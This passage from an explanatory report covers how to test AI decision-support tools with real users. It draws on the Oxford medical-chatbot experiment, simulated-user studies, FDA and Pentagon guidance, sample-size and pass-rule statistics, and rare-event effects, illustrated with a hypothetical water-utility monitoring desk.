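The form of the question affects the score too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes health chatbots' poor results partly to the format of the tests. Testers should therefore use the same prompts and input forms as the finished tool.

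### An experiment with 1,298 people

A bench test normally gives the tool a complete, well-organised case and scores the output directly. It leaves out what a person would have told the tool and how they would have used the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the effect of both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten invented medical scenarios.

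Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

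| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

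The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models succeeded, that odds ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. This was partly foreseeable from the bench test, in which the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases.

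During the experiment, two of the models also sometimes failed to answer before the connection timed out, so the researchers had to replace 98 participants. A test with many simultaneous requests might have found this fault beforehand.

### Where the right answers were lost

Accuracy first fell when participants described the symptoms to the models themselves. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of these conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

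Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset matters medically, but the model could have asked the first participant about it.

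The second loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had given a correct suggestion. Models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The same losses occur at the monitoring desk when an operator skips the maintenance form or closes a correct alert, and a bench test that uses completed forms would detect neither action.

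### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, and found that each model's score on them was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using that model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

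In the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models in everyday language. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, doing better than people on both measures.

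The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored an estimated 2 to 3 points higher on the course of action. If simulated scores tracked human ones exactly, that difference would also be 10 points. For naming a condition, simulated and human scores showed no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, and simulated scores that jump between 0 and 100 would flatten the relationship anyway. But even the upper ends of the 95% ranges are below 7 points.

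A developer who relied on the simulated patients would therefore have overestimated the tool and also looked for its problems in the wrong scenarios.

### Trained users, real symptoms and newer models

The Oxford participants were members of the public, whereas the operator of a decision-support tool usually has training and knows which facts matter. That can make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

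Benefits for trained users may be smaller in ordinary work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients but are not doctors. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients when the officers had a language model's help and 2.0% when they did not, a difference that was not significant. Training also does not guarantee that people use everything the tool offers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI help improved people's diagnostic performance, but people with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

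The invented scenarios are another limit because the participants had no pain to describe and no reason to be afraid. A real patient knows where it hurts but may be too frightened to explain it well, so results with real patients could be better or worse.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google assistant, which differed in their instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four questioned the user before settling on a diagnosis. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average in those four, counting a diagnosis as correct if it was among the assistant's first five suggestions.

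A better interface may therefore prevent much of the first loss without a change to the model. A bench test on complete cases would probably have rated all five versions about equally, because the questions help only when information is missing. Breda and colleagues measured the assistant's accuracy, not what users decided to do, so their study provides no evidence about the second loss. They also relied on participants to report their clinicians' diagnoses.

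The three models in the Oxford study, which participants used between August and October 2024, are now obsolete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, points out that a finding is not wrong just because the model is old. Participants' final answers were right at most half as often as the models' suggestions in conversation. If a newer model named a relevant condition every time and that ratio held, people would still be right in at most about half of cases. A newer model might also raise the ratio by giving clearer explanations, but only a test with people can establish whether it does.

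No published study seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment with current models. The closest is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* and completed in July 2025. It compares people using the DeepSeek model with the model alone, doctors, and people using a search engine.

### Newer simulated users

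Simulated users have improved since GPT-4o played the patient, but they are still easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

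The simulated users tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, and rarely got angry. In one comparison, 29% of people's messages were short but only 1% of GPT-4o's were, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Generally more capable models were not reliably more realistic users. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved but it resembled people less overall.

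The choice of simulated user can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A supplier could gain almost 9 points by choosing the simulated user that gives the highest score, so a buyer should ask which one the supplier used and request results with several.

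Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation also overstated the difficulty of the hardest tasks. People succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that simulated users had failed all five times. Part of that difference is due to chance, because the researchers selected those tasks for the simulated users' failures. The simulated results also matched those of Standard American English speakers more closely than those of African American Vernacular English speakers, so a simulation may be least reliable for the staff whose speech the model represents worst.

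Some developers now make simulated patients difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds the kinds of communication problems that real patients have, and the accuracy of the medical models it tested fell by about 16 to 22 points. Human raters gave the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency doctors talked to 48 simulated patients and rated them.

Expert ratings of how natural a simulated conversation seems do not establish that a tool which does well with simulated patients will do well with real ones, or that the simulation ranks two tools in the right order. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with human participants and got very different results. People settled for text that was good enough and had trouble with the interface, which the simulation had not revealed.

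### Cheap tests as a first filter

Simulated users can still be used early in development despite these weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. The first tests the AI alone, as a fast check of basic capability. The second uses simulated users and other substitutes for people while developers are still changing the design. The third tests systems close to deployment with real participants. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and people's biases, and recommend using simulated users only for screening and early revisions.

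A walkthrough belongs in the middle tier too. A specialist goes through a task screen by screen and asks at each step whether an operator would know what to do and have the information to do it. It takes an afternoon and needs no working model. For the monitoring desk, the division of labour might look like this:

| Fault | Cheapest test likely to find it |
|---|---|
| The tool takes 40 seconds to respond when ten alerts arrive together | Bench test |
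| Rewording a maintenance note reverses the advice | Bench test |
| The form has no field for a crew already on site | Walkthrough |
| Accepting takes one click and overriding takes five | Walkthrough |
| The tool never asks for a fact that it needs | Simulated user with instructions to withhold it |
| Operators take a score of 0.6 to mean "probably nothing" | User test |
| Operators stop checking the advice in the sixth hour | Operational test |

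A simulated user that communicates only through text cannot find faults in colour, layout or sound. It can reveal that the assistant failed to ask a necessary question only if its instructions make it withhold the answer until asked. If it volunteers everything, an assistant that asks questions first would only lengthen the conversation, and a developer who relied on the simulation might discard the feature that helped the Fitbit users.

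Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing designs broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of comparisons that includes easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. Suppose the water company has 20 versions of its display. Having 12 operators use each version for a full eight-hour shift would take 1,920 hours. If simulated users narrow the choice to two, the test takes 192 hours, and adding one version that the simulated users ranked low brings it to 288. If operators do best with the low-ranked version, the company should stop using the simulated ranking to decide which versions operators try.

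## Testing with operators: who takes part, how many, and what is measured

Simulated users and walkthroughs can cut the water company's 20 display designs to two, but only tests with operators can show whether they read a score of 0.6 correctly or notice wrong advice. A dozen operators are often enough to find confusing features, but measuring how often operators decide wrongly can take hundreds of decisions.

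In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that defence testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected how operators work with it. They simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a person, an AI system or both judged which roads were clear and chose the route. Changing only how the person and the AI shared the work significantly changed the results. The simulated people were sets of rules, so the simulation cannot show which arrangement suits real operators.

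### Typical operators or experts

The easiest people to recruit are often unrepresentative of the operators who will use the system. They include the supplier's engineers, who are already in the building, and the control room's best operator, who is usually keen to help. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense tells testers to assess the quality of training on representative troops and "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A golden crew is one picked by its unit for its skill or given extra practice.

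The same reasoning applies to every other measure in a user test. An engineer knows which inputs the tool handles badly, a contractor's employer wants the tool to pass, and a golden crew catches mistakes that most crews would miss.

Suppose a fifth of the water company's operators are specialists who follow 20% of the tool's wrong advice, and the rest follow 60% of it. A test with only specialists would give an over-reliance rate of 20%, within the contract's 30% limit, but the rate for the whole roster would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%.

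The FDA advises manufacturers not to use their own employees as test participants, except in the rare cases where all the users are employees. *Evaluating a Shared Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Arrest* describes a study at a Geneva hospital with 20 doctors and nurses who had experience of resuscitating children. The study similarly excluded anyone who had helped to develop the tool.

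Experts are still useful earlier, in walkthroughs of the design. For the test itself, the company can draw names by lot from each shift and from both new and long-serving staff. If it asks for volunteers instead, it will probably get people who like new software.

### Training before the test

Participants should get the same training that ordinary operators will get. If the company plans to train operators with a 30-minute video, testing people who have spent a full day with the supplier's trainer won't show how those operators will perform. The FDA considers a validation test invalid when participants have had different training from real users.

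People also forget what they have learned, so the FDA wants a gap between training and testing, which may be an hour's lunch break or several days. The water company could test its operators a week after the video, because many will go at least that long before they see their first difficult alert.

The briefing needs as much care as the training. Operators who are told that some of the day's advice is wrong will look for mistakes in a way they would not during normal work. Testers can truthfully tell operators that the tool is not perfect, which normal training should also cover, without revealing how many seeded cases contain wrong advice.

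When operators do badly, suppliers often offer to train them more. The FDA does not accept a promise of more training without evidence that it works, and a buyer can take the same position.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of ordinary alerts contains too little wrong advice to measure over-reliance. If the tool is right 95% of the time, an operator who handles 40 alerts sees about two wrong recommendations. Testers therefore deliberately add wrong recommendations until they make up perhaps half of the total.

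The overall score then needs correcting. Suppose operators follow 95% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice. In a test with equal numbers of each, they decide correctly in 72.5% of cases. With the usual mix of 95% right and 5% wrong advice, the figure is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or 92.75%.

This correction assumes that operators behave the same way with either mix, which is doubtful. People who often find the tool wrong start to check it more carefully, so a test with a lot of wrong advice probably makes over-reliance look lower than it will be in service. Only a test in which errors occur about as often as they normally do can show whether this happens.

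The wrong advice should also resemble the tool's real mistakes, which the bench test has already collected. Operators can easily reject an absurd recommendation, such as sending a crew to a station that closed last year. In each seeded case, the screen or the operator's other sources must contain enough information to reveal the error, because otherwise operators could catch it only by luck.

For medical devices, the FDA expects the test to cover every critical task, including rare ones. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. At the monitoring desk, closing an alert about a burst main near a hospital would be a critical task, even if it comes up once a year.

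### With and without the tool

To find out whether the tool helps, testers need operators to decide similar cases without it. For those cases, operators should have the alarm list and telephone they use now, rather than a blank screen.

One design is to give the tool to some operators and not to others. This is simple, but differences between people make the result less precise. If accuracy typically varies by about 10 percentage points between operators, two groups of 12 will differ by about 4 points by chance. If every operator works both with and without the tool, most of this variation cancels out because each person is compared with themselves.

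The order then matters, because people get faster with practice. Suppose the tool adds 0.3 minutes to each alert, and practice saves 0.5 minutes in the second session.

| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, then with it | 5.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 0.2 minutes faster |
| With the tool, then without it | 5.8 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 0.8 minutes slower |

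A supplier who always ran the session without the tool first could report a time saving that does not exist. If half the operators start with the tool and half start without it, the average is correctly 0.3 minutes slower with the tool.

Operators may also remember alerts they have seen, so testers can prepare two sets of similar alerts and have half of the operators use the tool on one set and half on the other. Two orders and two ways of assigning the sets make four groups, so having 12 operators gives three per group.

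Even when the order is balanced, the first session can affect the second. An operator who has used the tool all morning may keep checking the readings it usually lists, so the afternoon without it no longer accurately shows how operators worked before they had the tool. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this, but it again means comparing two separate groups, which gives a noisier result.

### How long each operator takes part

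Hospitals that test equipment before buying it tend to keep sessions short. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* describes how an Ontario hospital compared three models before buying 500 pumps. Three anaesthetists and fourteen nurses from four kinds of ward each did six tasks, with 10 minutes of training and 40 minutes of testing. The test ranked the pumps in the same order as a specialist's inspection had.

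A forty-minute session can be long enough to find out whether a nurse can program a pump. At the monitoring desk, an operator sees only eight alerts in that time, most of them while still getting used to the screen. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify how many times participants use a device. Each participant uses a public defibrillator once, because a bystander gets only one attempt, but a device that takes time to learn may need several uses, with results for each.

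The water company could run half-day sessions and report the error rate and handling time for each hour. If handling time is still falling in the last hour, the test was too short to predict normal speed. Half-day sessions will not measure how operators perform late in a shift or after months of use, when they may have stopped checking the advice.

### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four frameworks for testing AI, including one on how people and systems work together (CDAO, 2024). The Department of Defense guidebook summarises that framework as 13 concepts, each with an action for the test plan. The table lists eight of the concepts, each with an example from the monitoring desk.

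| Concept | What testers should do | Example at the monitoring desk |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how well users can predict the system's behaviour | Show operators sensor readings and ask whether the tool will raise an alert |
| Awareness of limits | Evaluate what users know about the system's limitations | Ask which stations the tool handles badly, and compare the answers with the bench test |
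| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and whether it matches performance | Compare how often operators follow advice about old and new pumps |
| Workload | Measure it at normal and abnormal levels, within safe limits | Record effort ratings and handling times at different alert rates |
| Usability | Evaluate each part in development tests and the whole in operational tests | Count failed attempts to override an alert |
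| Training quality | Assess it on representative users | Ask operators a week after training what a score of 0.6 means |
| Explanations | State which definition applies, and measure the effect on decisions and the mission | Give operators similar alerts with and without the explanation panel |
| Emergence | Pay for unscripted testing and follow up unexpected behaviour | Let operators, supervisors and repair crews work a session without a script |

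Emergence is behaviour that arises when people and systems interact, and that testing each part separately would not reveal. For example, operators might quietly agree to close every alert from one noisy station.

The framework has no off-the-shelf measures for two concepts, explanations and emergence, and calls for new survey scales for several others. The lack of a standard score for explanations matters less than it seems, because testers can still measure decisions and handling time with and without the panel. Emergence is harder to measure, since testers cannot count a behaviour before they know what it is. They have to watch, take notes and then design a test for the behaviour they observe.

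The guidebook also calls for measuring situational awareness, the user's grasp of what is going on, with more than the user's own report. It advises against committing to this without adequate resources. One method that needs fairly few resources is to blank the screen without warning and ask the operator which stations have falling pressure.

### Surveys and behaviour

Testers can ask operators how much they trust the tool, but the answers do not show whether operators rely on it at the right times. Suppose the tool is correct on 90% of alerts from old pumps and 60% of those from new ones. Operators rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and follow 90% of its advice on both. The high rating does not reveal that they rely on the tool just as much for new pumps, where it is much less accurate.

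Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, distinguish trust, a user's state of mind, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. They propose scoring trustworthiness with checklists about the system's development, including whether end users helped write the requirements. The answers can help testers decide what to test, but operators could still follow every recommendation from a tool that scores high.

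The FDA notes that a participant may make several errors without noticing any of them and have no complaints. It therefore wants testers to observe critical tasks directly and does not accept interviews as a substitute. It also rules out asking participants to think aloud during a validation test, because people don't normally work that way.

Interviews reveal problems that observation misses. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others do the task correctly but say afterwards that the same options on the screen confused them. With observation alone, testers would count only three of the five people who had a problem, and they would miss the ideas for a better screen that came out of the interviews.

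Whether the tool passes should depend on what operators do, and what they say should help explain the result. Surveys are most useful for measuring mental effort, which can be hard to judge from behaviour. An operator who keeps up with the alerts only by working as hard as possible can have the same handling time as one who finds the job easy, but may not be able to keep it up for a whole shift.

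### How many operators it takes to find a problem

If a problem affects a share p of operators, the chance that at least one of n operators runs into it is:

chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with 15 operators has a 54% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of operators, because the chance that none of the 15 is affected is 0.95^15, or 46%.

| Share of operators affected | 5 operators | 15 operators | 30 operators |
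|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

A small test is good at finding common problems but often misses rare ones. If a problem affects 5% of operators, the company would need to test 45 of them for a 90% chance that at least one runs into it, and the tester would still have to notice.

People sometimes put an average value of p into the formula to predict what share of all problems a test will find. This overestimates the share when some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose a display has ten problems, five that affect 40% of operators and five that affect 5%. The average is 22.5%, so the formula predicts that 15 operators will find 98% of the problems. They will find nearly all of the common ones but only about half of the rare ones, or 77% overall.

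If most of the problems found in a test affected only one operator each, there are probably others that affected none, and the company should test with more operators.

### Pass rules and chance

Finding no mistakes in a test is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If operators make no mistakes in 60 independent trials, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because a tool with that rate has a 4.6% chance of producing the same result. When no mistakes occur, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. For 15 trials without a mistake, a more exact calculation gives a limit of 18%.

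Most tests produce a few mistakes, so the contract needs a pass rule. The water company's contract allows operators to miss no more than 5% of real faults. Suppose the testers present 50 real faults and pass the tool if operators miss at most 2. The test will wrongly pass a tool with a true miss rate of 8% about 23% of the time, and wrongly fail one with a true miss rate of 4% about 32% of the time.

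| Pass rule | Chance of passing at a true rate of 8% | Chance of failing at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 wrong in 50 | 8% | 60% |
| At most 2 wrong in 50 | 23% | 32% |
| At most 3 wrong in 50 | 43% | 14% |
| At most 11 wrong in 200 | 12% | 11% |

With 50 decisions, a stricter pass rule lowers the buyer's risk of accepting a bad tool but raises the supplier's risk of having a good one rejected, and a looser rule does the reverse. Reducing both risks requires more decisions. Before the test, the two sides should agree on the rule and on whether a failed tool gets another attempt. If the rule allows at most 2 wrong decisions in 50, a tool with a wrong-decision rate of 8% has a 40% chance of passing at least one of two attempts.

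Comparisons need even more data. Testers need about 200 independent decisions with the tool and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. For a fall from 10% to 8%, they need about 3,200 of each. A user test can show that a tool makes a big difference on difficult cases, but it usually can't detect a small average gain.

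### Repeated cases from the same operator

All these calculations assume independent decisions. In practice, testers save money by giving each operator several cases, and an operator who misreads the score once will probably misread it again. If each of the operators decides m cases, the number of independent cases that would give equally precise results is:

effective cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

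Here r is the correlation between decisions by the same operator. It is 0 if a mistake does not help predict that operator's next decision, and 1 if each operator gets everything right or everything wrong. With 10 operators, 5 cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the 50 decisions are equivalent to 50 ÷ 1.8, or about 28, independent decisions.

This also weakens the pass rule of at most 2 errors in 50 decisions. In a standard model of such repeated decisions, a tool whose operators decide wrongly 8% of the time has about a 32% chance of passing, compared with 23% if the decisions were independent.

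Longer sessions do little to narrow down the average error rate, and adding operators would help much more. With the same correlation, 12 operators who handle 9 alerts each in 45 minutes produce 108 decisions, which count as about 42 independent ones. If they work a full eight-hour shift, they produce 960 decisions, which count as about 57. The extra 87 hours of staff time are worth paying for to find out how operators cope with a whole shift.

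A company with only 12 operators cannot recruit more for the test, but it doesn't need to if everyone who will use the tool takes part. Differences between operators then no longer make the result uncertain. The company should repeat the test when it hires new operators.

If all 10 operators see the same 5 alerts, one unusually hard alert can produce 10 mistakes. Giving operators different alerts of the same types makes the results depend less on any one alert.

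### Fifteen users per group

The best-known rule on numbers comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which recommends at least 15 participants in a human factors validation test of a medical device. If groups of users differ enough in their characteristics or tasks to affect how they use the device, the FDA recommends at least 15 from each group. For a hospital tool where nurses enter the data and doctors act on the score, that means at least 30 people.

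The figure is older than the 2016 guidance that made it familiar. According to Citeline's *Human Factors*, a trade publication reported it in May 2009 but did not make clear that it applied to final validation and not to the smaller tests during design.

The guidance supports the number with an experiment from Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). Sixty people tested a timesheet program, and Faulkner drew random sets from them to find out what smaller tests would have missed. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. Sets of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Sets of 30 averaged only 2 points more.

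Those percentages are shares of the problems that the 60 people found between them, so they exclude any problem that all 60 missed. They also come from testing a timesheet and may not apply to something as different as a sepsis score. The FDA acknowledges that the usual sample-size formulas rest on assumptions that don't hold in the real world, and calls 15 participants a practical minimum that may be too low for some devices.

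In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues reviewed the FDA's figure. According to *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy*, they concluded that no set number of participants guarantees a reliable test, because reliability depends on how good the participants are at exposing problems.

Another approach is to keep adding participants while the errors they might reveal would cost more than the extra testing. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* applied this to an adrenaline injector. After the first 20 participants, the initial estimate of the best sample size was 100. A missed fault in an emergency injector can be very expensive, so the method would give a smaller number for a device whose errors do little harm.

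Some researchers use fewer than 15. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* used 12 nurses and cited earlier work that found 5 to 8 participants detect 80% to 90% of problems. Faulkner's worst sets of five are a reason to be wary of that estimate. However, the 12 nurses came from different hospitals and departments and had varied experience, a mix that a larger group of volunteers from one ward would not have offered.

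The FDA's test is meant to find and explain use errors, and the agency does not judge the result against a numerical pass mark. Israelski describes the industry background in *Lessons Learned from Medical Device User Interface Design*. Manufacturers had set themselves targets, such as 90% of new users programming a pump in under 5 minutes, and then claimed success without explaining the risk from the failures they had seen.

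That is a good reason to investigate every serious failure, but a buyer of decision support also needs to know how often operators over-rely on the tool and how much time it adds. A test with fifteen participants cannot show that over-reliance is below 30%, particularly if each participant sees only one or two pieces of wrong advice. The FDA also tells manufacturers not to time tasks in the validation test unless they have defined speed as critical beforehand, so a tool can complete the process properly without anyone measuring whether it adds two minutes to each case.

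The FDA reissued its human factors guidance in August 2026, the first revision in ten years. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed an example report. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the expectations for validation testing as essentially unchanged. None of the listed changes concerns the number of participants, so the minimum of 15 appears to stand.

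A companion guidance from May 2026 changes what manufacturers send to the FDA. It sorts applications into three categories, and only the highest calls for a full validation report. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), more devices may need a validation study as a result, because human factors now come up in every review.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA briefing, gives the example of a company that improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing the screen, users or instructions. FDA staff place this change in the lowest category, so the company needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary.

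A new algorithm can change the number of false alarms and miss different lesions, even if the screen is identical. Doctors who have learned when to doubt the old version may doubt the new one in the wrong places. The staff stressed that the categories determine what a company submits, not what testing it should do. A hospital can therefore ask the supplier whether any doctors have used the new version on test cases, and run a short test of its own if none have.

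## Testing under working conditions: workload, rare events and tool errors

In a user test, the water company's operators work through prepared alerts in a quiet room. In an operational test, they work ordinary shifts at the real desk, or a close copy of it, while the telephone rings, the network slows down and the tool makes mistakes at its usual rate. An operational test costs more and gives testers less control, but it can reveal losses that occur only under these conditions.

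### What working conditions add

Testing with real equipment can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes a trial of a new weather satellite in early 2025. The ground station had trouble contacting the satellite in the time slots available. Staff traced the problem to slow copper data lines and replaced them with optical fibre.

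Other systems and people take up the operator's attention. The monitoring desk may still have its old alarm list, which raises a second alarm for the same fault. Telephone calls interrupt the operator, who then has to read the alert again. If rereading adds a minute to half of all alerts, the average handling time rises from 5 minutes to 5.5. At 10 alerts an hour, that is enough to more than double the average delay.

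Work also comes in peaks, which a test that avoids bad weather will miss. An operator who needs 5 minutes per alert can handle 12 an hour, so a storm that brings 15 an hour for three hours leaves nine alerts waiting. When new alerts drop back to the usual 10 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another four and a half hours.

Operators in an operational test should be free to work as they normally do. They might open alerts in batches, turn down the sound or keep notes on paper because the form is slow. In the satellite trial, testing stopped for three days because the ground station's authority to operate had lapsed. Afterwards the testers mostly watched normal operations instead of directing the operators, and DOT&E still judged the test adequate for its purpose.

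A drawback of that freedom is that operators may not do the task testers want to measure. DOT&E describes a test of billing software in the US military's health record system in which testers couldn't collect data on insurance claims because staff were still working through a backlog of claims from the old system.

The tool's errors also occur at their natural rate. If 12 operators each work five eight-hour shifts at 10 alerts an hour, they handle 4,800 alerts. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time gives them 240 pieces of wrong advice, infrequent enough that operators have no special reason to expect them. The company still has to find out which advice was wrong, for example by sending crews to a random sample of closed alerts.

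Mistakes in a live test can do damage. The company could have a second operator watch the old alarm list, with authority to send a crew, but this doubles the staff time. Replaying a recorded day at a copy of the desk is safer, but operators may be less careful when they know that nobody will lose their water supply, or may try harder because testers are watching.

### What an alert means when events are rare

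Prevalence is the share of cases in which the event is present. Developers often test a tool on a set in which half the cases contain the event, because this gives them enough events to measure. In service, prevalence may be 1%.

Suppose a tool catches 90% of real events and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. In a test set of 10,000 items, half of them real events, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 events and 500 of the other 5,000 items, so 90% of its 5,000 alerts are real.

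At 1% prevalence, the same 10,000 items contain 100 real events. The tool flags 90 of them, along with 10% of the other 9,900 items, which is 990 false alerts. Only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, or 8.3%, are real.

| Real events among 10,000 items | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

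If s is the share of real events that the tool catches, f the share of other items that it wrongly flags, and p the prevalence, then:

share of alerts that are real = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The tool is equally good in every row. But an operator who got used to it on the test set would expect 9 in 10 alerts to be real, when in service 11 in 12 are false. At 5 minutes each, the 990 false alerts take more than 82 hours to handle.

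At 1% prevalence, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from 10% to about 0.1%, for 90% of alerts to be real while the system still catches 90% of events. A buyer should therefore do this calculation before paying for any test with operators. It needs only the two rates from the bench test and an estimate of how common the event is.

Items without an alert are also much less likely to be real events when events are rare. In the half-and-half test set, 10% of these items are real events. At 1% prevalence, only about 0.1% are, or 10 in 8,920. Operators who ignore unflagged items will therefore nearly always be right, but they will have little chance of finding the 10 events that the tool missed.

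The calculation assumes that the tool's two rates stay the same outside the test set, which may not be true. If developers chose clear-cut events for the test, the tool will catch fewer in service. If they chose confusing false cases to make the test hard, the tool may raise fewer false alarms in service than it did in the test.

### What people notice when events are rare

Rarity also affects how well people search. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed a much larger share of the objects when few images contained one. They also tended to stop searching sooner, which is reasonable when there is rarely anything to find.

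Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that some of these misses happened because people had got into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and noticed the object too late. When the researchers let them correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared in that task. In later experiments, a correction button helped less when the search was hard. An undo button is still easy to test at the monitoring desk, where an operator may close 11 false alerts in a row and then close a real one by reflex.

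The effect also appears in skilled work. In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe placed mammograms with known answers among a screening clinic's ordinary cases. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in a test session where cancers were common.

People can still miss rare events when software marks suspicious areas, because the marks can be wrong. In a 2022 study of searches for rare cancers on mammograms, Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the software's marks. This supports asking users for a first decision before showing them advice, at least for rare events.

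Part of the change in behaviour follows from the odds. Suppose the operator checks the gauges after each alert and forms an impression of how serious it looks. On some scale, false alerts average 0 and real ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should send a crew when the impression is above this cut-off:

cut-off = 1 + ½ × ln(number of false alerts ÷ number of real alerts)

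| | Test set, 9 in 10 alerts real | In service, 1 in 12 alerts real |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 2% | 58% |
| False alerts acted on | 54% | 1% |

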